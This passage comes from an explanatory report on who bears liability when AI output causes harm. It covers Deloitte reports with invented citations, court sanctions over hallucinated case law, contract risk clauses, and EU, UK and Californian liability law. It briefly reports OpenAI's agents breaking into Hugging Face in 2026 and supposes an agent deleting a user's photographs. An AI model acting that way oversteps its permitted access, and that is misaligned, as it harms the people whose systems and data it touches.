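The work involved at least two AI tools, though press reports often mention only one. The department had agreed to a set of tools based on ChatGPT for analysing software code. It held the licence and ran the tools in its own account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance released, Deloitte said that just before delivering the work, its staff had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI platform, to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte did not say which version of ChatGPT they used, but the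 client had agreed to AI only for analysing code.

Deloitte's staff had been trained to check AI outputs against the original sources, and they reviewed the outputs before using them, but they caught only some of the errors. A model asked to fill in a missing title or page number can easily make one up, but staff may have seen completing a citation as clerical work that needed little checking.

The corrected report, which the department published in October 2025, disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI. In a letter to the department listing its changes, Deloitte described this addition as a record of the agreed tools, which the department licensed and hosted, for the technical part of the review. The list does not include any disclosure of MyAssist or of any AI's part in the citations. The disclosure therefore covered the tool the client had approved, but the errors came from tasks for which the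 client had not approved AI. Readers could easily have mistaken the disclosure for an explanation of the false references.

The two sides also disagreed about what Deloitte had told its client. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that the employment department knew the nature and cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a senior official at the employment department, replied that Deloitte's staff had apologised at once for poorly transcribed references but had never attributed them to AI. She asked Deloitte to correct the statement in writing. She also asked it to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, because that payment depended on a report of professional quality and Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

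Deloitte repaid the instalment, which was about 22% of the original contract value. The Greens senator Barbara Pocock thought it should have repaid everything. No court considered the dispute, and the size of the repayment seems to have come from the payment schedule rather than any estimate of the damage, so it is a poor guide to what a court would have awarded.

In October, Deloitte (2025) sent the department an apology from its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, who took responsibility for staff not following "appropriate review and oversight processes". She was admitting a failure in Deloitte's own work, which goes further than volunteering to answer for something that was nobody's fault. Deloitte did not suggest in any of these letters that OpenAI should answer for the errors.

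The settlement did nothing for people outside the contract. Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), the shorter document that accompanied the report, contains a notice that the work is solely for the Australian Government and that Deloitte accepts no duty of care to anyone else. This makes it harder for a welfare recipient to show that she reasonably relied on the report. The notice doesn't answer Crawford, because her complaint would be that Deloitte attributed books to her that she didn't write, and that doesn't depend on her having relied on anything.

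### Newfoundland, Wellington and Western Australia

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page plan to deal with its shortage of nurses and doctors. In November 2025 The Independent, a local news outlet, found that the plan cited papers that do not exist, some of them to support cost-effectiveness analyses. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) adds that some of the supposed co-authors had never worked together. Deloitte Canada replied that AI had not written the report, but that staff had "selectively used" it to support a small number of citations.

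Deloitte Canada also called itself "fully responsible for the quality of our work", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. So it mentioned AI's minor role to reassure people about the findings, without suggesting that anyone else should answer for the mistakes. The province's premier, Tony Wakeham, took the same view. CTV News' *NL government pledges strict review on AI use* quotes him telling reporters that clients who hire professional organisations don't expect this kind of thing in their reports.

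But accepting responsibility in a press statement had few consequences for Deloitte. When Paoli wrote, in late November 2025, nobody had announced a refund. *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that a resident complained to the province's accounting regulator, which decided to investigate but then concluded that it could not. Apparently, Deloitte's corporate structure keeps its consulting work outside the accounting profession's oversight. A client that trusts a consultancy partly because accountants are regulated may therefore be relying on a protection it doesn't have.

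Brake also obtained emails showing that Deloitte had helped the government write its response to The Independent's investigation. A government that has published a plan and wants to carry it out has its own reasons to play down the errors, and may not want to sue. Brake reported separately that the province has since given itself the power to approve, refuse or audit a supplier's use of AI.

Wellington's city council paid NZ$435,000 for a review of its spending, which Deloitte completed in 2025 with errors in the figures. Deloitte concluded that the council had 330 more staff than it should, and RNZ (2025) reported an average saving of NZ$33.9 million from cutting them. According to Wong (2026) in *Mayor*, it later emerged that Deloitte had counted some employees again as vacant posts, used three-year-old employment data, and treated part-time staff as if they earned full-time salaries. It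 overstated staff costs by NZ$21.5 million. Council papers gave 284 as a more accurate number of excess staff, without correcting for other assumptions that might also be wrong.

The mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview in September 2026 that AI had written "large chunks" of the report, but he didn't say which ones. The week before, Deloitte had stood by the report and said that it uses AI where appropriate and that a human has to sign off any analysis. Nobody has shown that AI caused the double counting, and people also make this kind of mistake in spreadsheets. The council's complaint that the figure of 330 was wrong is the same whether or not AI caused the error.

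The Wellington report also raises the problem of small print. According to the PSA (2025), a union that represents council staff, the small print included a warning that the assumptions needed validating and that nobody should rely on the report for decisions. The union was defending its members' jobs, so it had a motive to stress this. But according to Inside Government's *Wellington City Council releases Deloitte report* (2025), the council's chief executive, Matt Prosser, also called the report a "diagnostic snapshot" and said the council's job was now to test it.

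A client may sensibly buy a quick outside opinion and test it afterwards, but it seems wrong to offer a figure as exact as 330, together with the savings, and then withdraw it in the fine print. The warning's legal effect depends on the original contract. If the council had ordered advice it could act on, the supplier could not normally take back that promise with a note that first appeared in the finished report. If the council had ordered a preliminary view, the note would describe what it had bought.

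Western Australia's government paid Deloitte A$166,000 for an analysis of merging three universities in Perth. Deloitte disclosed in the report that it had used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. According to Stanciuc's *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (2026), the report cited sources that do not exist, which readers first pointed out on Reddit. It also gave a total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million. In October 2026 the government told Deloitte to correct and reissue the report, then pressed it for a quick refund. The government evidently did not believe that it had accepted the risk of errors because Deloitte had disclosed its use of AI.

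After each of the four reports, somebody said that the errors left the conclusions intact. This is plausible for many of the false references, but it is an awkward defence, because if Deloitte could delete a source without changing anything, the source had not been supporting the conclusion. Rudge complained that the Australian report's writers had not read the academic work they cited and had used it as "tokens of legitimacy". The defence is weaker still for the Wellington report, where the number of excess staff was the main finding.

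### False citations in court

Courts have been stricter than these clients. The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to the New York federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking the decisions. When the airline's lawyers could not find them and the judge asked for copies, the two men supplied text that ChatGPT had also made up.

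Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but under the court's rules, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches that he has made reasonable enquiries about its contents. Neither LoDuca, who trusted Schwartz, nor Schwartz, who trusted ChatGPT, met that duty. Castel imposed the fine partly because of how they had defended the invented cases.

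In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), two law firms represented a woman who was suing her insurer in California. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools, including specialist legal research products, to produce an outline that contained false citations. Lawyers at K&L Gates received the outline and put the material into a brief, without knowing or asking whether AI had produced it. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 in the brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist.

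Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed by the court to handle disputes over evidence, had found the argument persuasive until he tried to look up the cases. He ordered the two firms to pay about $31,100 between them. K&L Gates could not excuse itself by blaming the firm that had supplied the outline, just as the consultancy cannot excuse itself by blaming its tool vendor. K&L Gates had also had a chance to correct the brief when Wilner asked about two of the citations, but its revised version still contained other errors. Wilner did not penalise the client, but because of her lawyers' mistake he refused the order for evidence that she had requested.

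In the English case *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with the help of AI. Of the 45 authorities in the documents before the court, 18 did not exist. The High Court found it extraordinary that a lawyer should depend on his client for the accuracy of legal research, and referred him to his professional regulator even though the client had supplied the false citations.

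Lawyers owe these duties to the court, which has signed no contract with them and has not agreed to hold anyone else responsible instead. K&L Gates and Ellis George could agree between themselves who would pay the $31,100, but no agreement between them could remove either firm's duty to check. A consultancy's client, however, can agree to change the duties the consultancy owes it.

### Separating the making of the work from its use

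The market has no standard way of changing them yet. Morgan Lewis proposes dividing responsibility according to control, so that the service firm answers for producing the work and the client answers for what it supplies and how it uses the result.

| | Service firm answers for | Client answers for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before delivery | Meeting the specification, using approved tools, testing the work | The data and instructions it supplies |
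| After delivery | Defects that were already in the work | Its own changes, and uses outside the agreed purpose |
| Checking | The checks it agreed to make | Decisions it takes without a review it agreed to carry out |

Morgan Lewis applies this to a software module and a financial model. A firm that delivers a module with a security hole is liable for it. If the client later changes the code without retesting it, the client bears the risk of that change. A firm that builds a financial model must follow the specification, but it isn't responsible for decisions based on bad figures from the client.

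The division works well for Deloitte's Australian report. The department supplied tools for analysing code, and if those tools had misread the code, it and Deloitte could have argued about whose mistake it was. But Deloitte's staff chose to use AI on the citations, so the division makes Deloitte responsible for those errors, even though the department was paying for a licence to a similar model.

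Making the client answer for its inputs works less well when the client pays the firm partly to judge them. *Al-Haroun* is an extreme example. If the council gave the consultancy a drawing with the wrong length for the footbridge, a competent engineer on site would notice, and the council could fairly complain if she didn't. She would find it much harder to detect an error in the council's count of weekly pedestrians. The contract could therefore make the client answer for its inputs except where a competent professional would have questioned them.

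Both parties can also contribute to an error. If the council had written the footbridge inspection notes, their mention of a planned load test would have been accurate, but a clearer note might have prevented the false sentence. It would be odd to make the council pay for a true sentence that a model misread, so an exclusion for client inputs should apply only when those inputs are wrong.

### What the contract can require

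A clause on disclosure and consent should cover tasks as well as tools. The Australian department had agreed to generative AI for analysing code, and a clause that only said "generative AI" was permitted would have let Deloitte use it for the citations too. The clause should also require the firm to ask again when its plans change, since its staff may turn to AI on the last day to tidy up footnotes. *10 Critical Clauses For AI Vendor Contracts* (Gouchev, 2025) suggests that firms tell their clients in the contract that they use AI and that a human does the final review. This is useful for planning checks, but consenting to the use of AI does not mean the client has agreed to pay for its mistakes.

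Some clients also ask for testing and measurable standards of accuracy, and the right standard depends on the work. A firm can promise that every source in a report exists, because it can look each one up before delivery. It cannot promise that every forecast will come true, but it can promise to test the method on past years and report the error. For the footbridge, the most useful promise would be that the consultancy holds a dated record of every test mentioned in the report.

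An acceptance clause gives the client a period in which to inspect the work and reject it. Acceptance tests work better for software, which the client can run, than for reports, in which an invented reference looks like a real one. Seven weeks passed between the date on Deloitte's Australian report and the newspaper's questions, so a 30-day acceptance period would have run out. By then the department had paid the last instalment and had to ask for it back. A client can protect itself with a term saying that acceptance doesn't cover hidden defects, or by holding back part of the fee until somebody has checked a sample of the sources.

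A requirement for human review is easy to write and easy to satisfy on paper. Deloitte's staff reviewed the AI outputs in the Australian report, and the junior engineer with thirty reports was also carrying out a required review. A better clause specifies what the reviewer must check, such as each citation against its source, and requires the firm to keep a record of the checks.

Morgan Lewis suggests correction or re-performance as the first remedy for ordinary defects, meaning that the firm that sold the work fixes it or does it again. This is cheap for the firm and often what the client most wants. The Western Australian government also began by telling Deloitte to redo its report (Times Higher Education, *Revise and resubmit*, 2026). But the wrong totals came to light only after that order, and the government then wanted its money back faster.

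Re-performance has two weaknesses. The first is that the firm that missed the errors is usually the one that looks for them again. Deloitte put its chief risk officer in charge of what it called an independent review of the Australian report, but the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026. A client could ask for an outside reviewer at the firm's expense. The second weakness has no such remedy, because a corrected report does little for a client that has already acted on the old one and cannot undo an injury the old one caused.

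The contract usually caps the supplier's liability for losses that redoing the work cannot repair. Morgan Lewis would leave ordinary defects under the general cap and allow separate or higher caps for risks such as copyright infringement and breaches of confidentiality or data protection rules. An invented load test would then count as an ordinary defect, although it could easily cost the council more than a copied photograph would. A client buying safety advice might therefore want a higher cap for factual errors in that advice.

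### When the client has to check everything

Morgan Lewis would also exclude the firm's liability where the client fails to carry out an agreed safeguard, such as reviewing the work before acting on it. This is fair if the safeguard is specific and the client can perform it. But a clause that requires the client to "verify all AI-assisted content before use" could return the whole risk to the client, because the firm could respond to any serious error by arguing that full verification would have found it. To avoid bearing the loss, the client would have to redo work it had already paid for.

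The objection is strongest where the client hired the firm because it lacked the expertise itself. The footbridge council has no engineers, so an invented load test looks real to its officials. Suppose a review by a sensible official would catch one such error in 20. If the council skips the review, it bears the full loss under a broad exclusion, even though the review had only a 5% chance of preventing that loss.

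A supporter of client review could cite the Wellington case, because the council knew which of its posts were vacant and which of its staff worked part-time, and its own papers set out many of the errors. Asking a client to confirm facts about itself is reasonable, and probably a cheaper way to catch double counting than having the consultants reconstruct the payroll. But that doesn't mean the council should have had to find faults in the method of calculation, which was what it was paying the consultants for.

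So the contract should list each check the client must make. The footbridge council could agree to confirm that the report describes the right bridge, that the closure dates are correct, and that its staff remember any test the report mentions. The last check would have caught the false sentence, and an official could have done it with a phone call. The exclusion should apply only to losses that the missed check would probably have prevented. It should also depend on whether the council took the agreed steps. Otherwise the firm could treat any error the council missed as proof that nobody had really looked.

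### Contracts that do not match

Even with a good client contract, a service firm can be exposed to liability if its contract with the tool vendor was written for a different purpose. Gouchev describes a marketing agency that promises its client full ownership of a campaign, while its AI vendor grants the agency only a non-transferable licence. The agency breaks its promise as soon as it uses the tool, even if the campaign is excellent.

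In another of Gouchev's examples, a healthcare staffing firm used an AI tool to screen candidates for hospitals. The firm had promised a hospital that humans would review all hiring recommendations, and had agreed to cover any discrimination claims. The tool's vendor supplied its outputs "as is" and limited its liability to one month's fees. After a candidate complained of discrimination, it emerged that nobody had tested the tool for bias. The firm lost a contract worth $3 million a year and spent $380,000 on lawyers and fixing its procedures. Gouchev doesn't name the firm, and she sells advice on such contracts, but the mismatch between the firm's two contracts is plausible because AI suppliers usually promise little.

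Her solution is to compare the two contracts before using the tool, and then either renegotiate with the vendor or not use the tool for that client's work. A small consultancy will rarely get a large developer to change its terms, but it can promise its client less, charge more, or check the work more thoroughly.

When the contracts don't match, the liability caps show most clearly how the loss is divided. Suppose the consultancy reports a failed load test that never took place, and the council spends £2,000,000 replacing a sound bridge. The consultancy's contract with the council caps its liability at £800,000. The tool vendor's cap is £60,000, and the developer's is £20,000. Assume every claim succeeds and no disclaimer or exclusion applies.

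| Party | Loss or liability | Recovers from the next party | Bears in the end | Share of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client | £2,000,000 | £800,000 | £1,200,000 | 60% |
| Service firm | £800,000 | £60,000 | £740,000 | 37% |
| Tool vendor | £60,000 | £20,000 | £40,000 | 2% |
| Developer | £20,000 | Nothing | £20,000 | 1% |

The council bears whatever exceeds the consultancy's cap. The developer bears its own cap in full, and each party between the developer and the council bears the difference between its own cap and the next one. These shares don't depend on who was careless. They would be the same if the consultancy's engineer had never opened the draft, or if the developer had hidden a known fault, unless hiding it meant the cap no longer applied.

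The council gains nothing if the developer or the vendor accepts a higher cap. If the developer raised its cap to £1,000,000, it would still pay only £60,000, because that is all the vendor has lost. The vendor would then bear nothing, and the council and the consultancy would be no better off. If the vendor raised its cap to £500,000, the consultancy's share would fall to £300,000, but the council would still bear £1,200,000. The council can reduce its share only by negotiating a higher cap with the consultancy, which may charge a higher fee in return.

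The consultancy bears most of a smaller loss. If the council lost £500,000, it would recover the full amount, and the consultancy would bear £440,000. The consultancy therefore has good reason to check its drafts even though its liability is capped, because most mistakes cost less than £800,000.

Assuming that every claim succeeds understates the possible losses at the client's end of the chain. If the vendor's disclaimer defeated the consultancy's claim, the consultancy would bear the full £800,000. If the council had skipped a review that its contract required, a broadly worded exclusion could leave it with the entire £2,000,000, so the review clause deserves as much of a council's attention as the cap.

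## Laws that limit how far liability can be shifted

The calculation that left the council with 60% of its loss and the developer with 1% assumed that courts would enforce every liability cap. They do not always do so, and a person who signed no contract, such as the walker, may have a claim that contracts between companies cannot reduce.

### Unreasonable terms

In England the main statute is the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which today mostly governs contracts between businesses. A business cannot use a contract term or notice to exclude its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can limit its liability for other losses from negligence only if the term is reasonable. The same test applies to a clause in its written standard terms that limits its liability for breaking the contract. The business has to show that the term was reasonable when the parties made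 the contract, so the size of the eventual loss doesn't determine whether the term passes the test.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no need for new contract law on AI and expects the established rules on limiting liability to apply in the ordinary way, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). Older software disputes are therefore a useful guide, and one of them resembles the footbridge case. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), a council bought software to help it set a local tax. The software overstated the number of taxpayers, so the council set the tax too low. The judge put the loss at about £1.3 million, a figure the Court of Appeal later reduced, but the supplier's standard terms limited its liability to £100,000. The courts held that limit unreasonable because the supplier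 was a large company with £50 million of insurance and could not justify such a low figure, and because the council had a weak bargaining position.

The consultancy's £3,000 cap looks even less reasonable against a loss of £400,000, but International Computers had sold a system for one particular job, whereas the drafting product's vendor charges a small subscription and didn't know about the bridge. Courts also tend to hold experienced businesses to their bargains. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a clause that limited a software supplier's liability to the price paid, although the customer claimed more than fifty times as much. The two companies had similar bargaining power and had negotiated the terms.

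A disclaimer of accuracy is harder to challenge than a cap, because the supplier can argue that it broke no promise. The Act partly addresses this by barring a business from using its standard terms to claim the right to deliver something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected, unless the term is reasonable. The consultancy would say that it expected a drafting product not to invent load tests. The vendor would reply that its warnings, and years of news reports about invented citations, should have led any engineer to expect this. The vendor probably has the better argument, unless it had advertised the product as using only the facts in the user's notes.

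The Act is stricter about attempts to disclaim a duty of care. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a building society, which passed his report to the buyer with a notice disclaiming responsibility for its accuracy. He had not checked whether the chimneys were still properly supported after an earlier owner's alterations, and they later fell through the roof. The surveyor argued that, because of the notice, he owed the buyer no duty. The House of Lords still applied the reasonableness test and found the notice unreasonable, because the buyer had paid for the valuation and could not easily afford another, the work was not difficult, and the surveyor could insure against mistakes.

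So a notice in the footbridge report saying that only the council may rely on it cannot defeat the walker's claim for her leg injury. It might defeat a claim by another business that read the report and lost money, if a court thought the business should have paid for its own advice.

These protections may not apply if another country's law governs the contract, as it often does when the supplier is American. The Act still applies if the supplier chose foreign law mainly to evade it, but that is hard to prove when the supplier uses its home law with every customer.

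### What consumers cannot give up

Consumers have stronger protection. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to her detriment. A 2019 EU directive on digital content and services requires software to be of the quality a consumer can reasonably expect, and in most cases this applies even if she provides personal data instead of money. The supplier can fall below that standard only if it tells her specifically how the product falls short and she expressly and separately accepts this.

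A general sentence in the terms about possible errors would not meet that condition. The provider may not need to meet it, though, because a consumer who knows anything about chatbots can reasonably expect some mistakes. A general chatbot that occasionally gets a date wrong may be what she agreed to, but a paid tax assistant that invents allowances probably is not. Even if her claim succeeds, the directive entitles her only to a working product, a lower price or a refund. National law determines whether she can also recover the penalty the tax office charged her.

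The consultancy can't rely on either directive because it isn't a consumer. National law sometimes helps businesses in its position. German courts, for example, also review standard terms in contracts between businesses.

### Injured people and defective software

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must let people claim compensation for injuries from defective software without proving that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and expressly counts software as a product. Article 15 stops companies from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to the injured person.

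Suppose the footbridge is in Rotterdam, and the walker can show that the drafting product was defective. The tool vendor is liable as the manufacturer because it developed the product or put its name on it. The developer, which supplied the model as a component, is also liable if a defect in the model made the product defective. If both companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from whoever imported the product or represents the manufacturer there. If nobody in the EU fits these descriptions, she can ask a distributor to name its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month. Carelessness by the council does not reduce what any of them owes her, but her own carelessness might.

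The consultancy is not a manufacturer if it only uses the product. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. She puts no product on the market, so any liability for mistakes in the letters arises under the ordinary rules. A consultancy that builds its own drafting tool counts as a manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes someone who develops a product for their own use. A consultancy that substantially modifies somebody else's tool and supplies it to others also counts as one. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

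Article 15 protects only the injured person, so companies can still divide the cost among themselves. If the walker recovers €400,000 from the vendor, and the vendor's contract with the developer validly caps the developer's liability at €20,000, the vendor may have to bear the remaining €380,000. The directive expressly lets a large manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product agree not to recover compensation from that firm.

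### Is a false sentence a defective product?

The walker would struggle to claim under the directive because it does not cover information. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) exclude the content of digital files such as e-books. This follows *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), which the EU's Court of Justice decided under the old law. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

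A vendor could argue that the sentence about the load test also counts as information. The walker would reply that the newspaper only carried a columnist's mistake, whereas the drafting product created the mistake by running. The recitals give her some support, since they describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". No court has yet ruled on this point under the new law. Her case still seems weak, because the consultancy adopted the sentence as its own before anyone acted on it, and its report was a service, which the directive does not cover. A patient has a much better case if software sets the rate of an insulin pump, because the patient can come to harm without anyone believing a false statement. If a chatbot tells a user to mix two dangerous cleaning products, the strength of the user's case is somewhere between the two.

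If the directive does apply, several of the usual defences fail. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. According to the recitals, a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by adding warnings, so a notice like the one that helped OpenAI in *Walters* would count for less. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias took nearly the opposite view, that the manufacturer of the adaptive lift could not be liable.

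Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that arise after a product leaves them, but this exemption does not apply if the cause is software they still control, including an update or a missing safety update. They can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That argument seems bound to fail for hallucination, a well-known problem, but it could work for a new kind of failure. Countries may also drop this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), while Germany keeps it for most products. The developer also has a defence if the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions, for example if the vendor told the model never to leave a section of a report blank.

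### What the claimant has to prove

A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and most people would be unable to prove a defect in a language model. The directive makes this easier. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, and even to compile new documents from its records. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm.

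If the evidence is still too technical to settle the matter, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that whatever she cannot prove is at least likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works, or even why that makes her case hard to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Lawmakers wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof, but the effect may be much the same for a company that kept no test results.

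### Losses outside the directive

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. Most of the harm in the examples so far is therefore not covered.

| Who suffers | Loss | Could the directive cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
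| The walker | A broken leg | Yes, if the false sentence counts as a defect in the product |
| The council | £2,000,000 to replace a sound bridge | No, because it is not a natural person |
| The kiosk owner | A summer's trade | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The woman whose benefits stopped | Several weeks' payments | No, for the same reason |
| A job applicant like Derek Mobley | Discrimination | No, not by itself |
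| The man whose neighbours drove him out | His home and reputation | Only if he suffered recognised psychological harm or another covered kind of damage |

People whose losses are excluded have to rely on other law, usually contract or negligence. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped some of them. Liability would still have depended on fault, but claimants could have obtained evidence about high-risk AI systems, and courts could in some cases have presumed that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. These rules would have applied only to losses that national law already compensated, so the kiosk owner would have gained nothing in a country that doesn't compensate purely financial loss.

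The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That reply misses part of the complaint, because the AI Act is mainly about preventing harm and does not determine who compensates people when prevention fails.

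One of the critics, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the problem of harm during testing, before commercial release. The new directive leaves this gap because a manufacturer has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive even without this defence, because it is a company.

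### Which products, and in which countries

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but a correction in May changed the date. Older products stay under the old law. However, a chatbot that has been available for years could come under the new rules if an update or its own continued learning substantially modifies it, because the directive then treats it as newly supplied. It is unclear how much a model must change to count as substantially modified, and suppliers and claimants are likely to disagree about it.

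An injured person cannot rely on the directive against a private company until it becomes national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted only three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts and five that had made no known public progress. Germany published its new law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky, but on 4 December the Austrian parliament's website still showed no government bill. If a country misses the deadline, its judges should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to claim against the state for the delay.

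In the United Kingdom, the walker's rights would depend on whether the bridge was in Northern Ireland or Great Britain. CMS's *Transposition Time* explains that Northern Ireland has to adopt the directive. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies, and it generally treats software as a product only if the software is part of a physical object. In Clyde & Co's example, the Act covers a smart fridge but probably not a separate AI system. In England, the walker would therefore have to prove negligence.

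### California bars one defence

Since 1 January 2026, the Californian statute AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers every company in the footbridge chain, from the developer to the consultancy.

The statute creates no new duty, and claimants still have to establish liability under the ordinary rules. Defendants keep all their other defences. They can argue that the AI's output did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen harm of that kind, or that another person or company was partly at fault. The tool vendor could therefore still argue that the consultancy's check was careless, and the consultancy could still argue that the vendor should have given a warning.

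The arguments that AB 316 permits can come very close to the one it forbids. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's family photographs while tidying a disk. The developer cannot argue in court that the agent did this on its own. But the developer can argue that it tested the agent for months and never saw it delete a file without permission, because that is evidence about what was foreseeable. In Matthias's terms, AB 316 removes the excuse that the company had no control over the machine at the time, but leaves the excuse that the company could not have known what the machine would do. The statute's practical effect is probably small, because negligence law had never made a machine's independence a complete excuse. It may matter most before juries, who might otherwise be inclined to blame the machine.

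### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, and a company can take on a role without meaning to. The heaviest duties fall on the provider of a high-risk system, and Article 25 determines when a company further down the supply chain becomes the provider. For example, a recruitment agency could become one if it subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot and sets it up to rank job applicants.

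1. The agency first has to establish whether this use is high-risk. It is, because the Act's list includes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.
2. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. It also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk, which is what the agency has done.
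3. The agency now has the provider's duties. It must manage risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs, arrange human oversight and show that the system meets the Act's standards.
4. The chatbot's original provider no longer counts as the provider of this system, but it must give the agency the necessary information and reasonable technical help. It escapes this duty if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.
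5. The agency needs a written agreement with each company that supplies an AI system, component or service for its ranking system. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help the agency needs in order to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

These rules stop a developer from using a contract to make the agency responsible while giving it no information, but companies can still use contracts to limit their own obligations in two ways. A company that only puts its name on somebody else's system can agree that the original provider will keep the provider's obligations. A supplier can avoid the duty to help in step 4 by including one clear sentence that rules out high-risk uses. This is fair to the supplier if a customer ignores the exclusion. But if every large developer included one, a small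 company would need a specially negotiated contract before it could safely build a hiring tool on a general-purpose model.

Even a cooperative supplier may not have the information the agency needs. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for hiring systems. They found that a company building on someone else's model is ultimately responsible for compliance but may struggle to get the technical evidence that it complies. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to the companies that build on those models. Reed and colleagues point out that this information is generic. A developer must document known biases in its training data, but it need not work out how the risks of a bank using the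 model in Frankfurt differ from those of using it in London.

AI agents make the division of roles less clear. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act assumes systems have clear limits and fairly stable risks, which fits agents badly. If an office manager tells a general-purpose agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent scores the applicants without being told to, the manager has arguably used it for a high-risk purpose. It is much less obvious that she has changed its intended purpose and so made her firm a provider.

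Nobody has to comply with the high-risk duties yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in June the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed them. The stated reason was that the technical standards and testing arrangements were not ready. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the agency's, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

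The delay also affects people who claim compensation. Under the product liability directive, failure to keep legally required logs can lead a court to presume a defect. If the AI Act does not yet require those logs, their absence does not support that presumption. The footbridge drafting product would probably not be high-risk in any case, because it only writes reports.

### Regulated firms and outsourced work

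UK financial firms take on regulatory responsibilities as a condition of being allowed to do business. A bank that outsources an important function remains fully responsible to its regulators for how the supplier performs it. Senior managers are also personally accountable for the areas they run, although they can defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable steps. If a bank's AI system gives customers unsuitable advice, the bank cannot satisfy the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) by pointing to the supplier's disclaimer.

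European data protection authorities take a similar view. Reed and colleagues describe a scoring system at the Dutch tax authority that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

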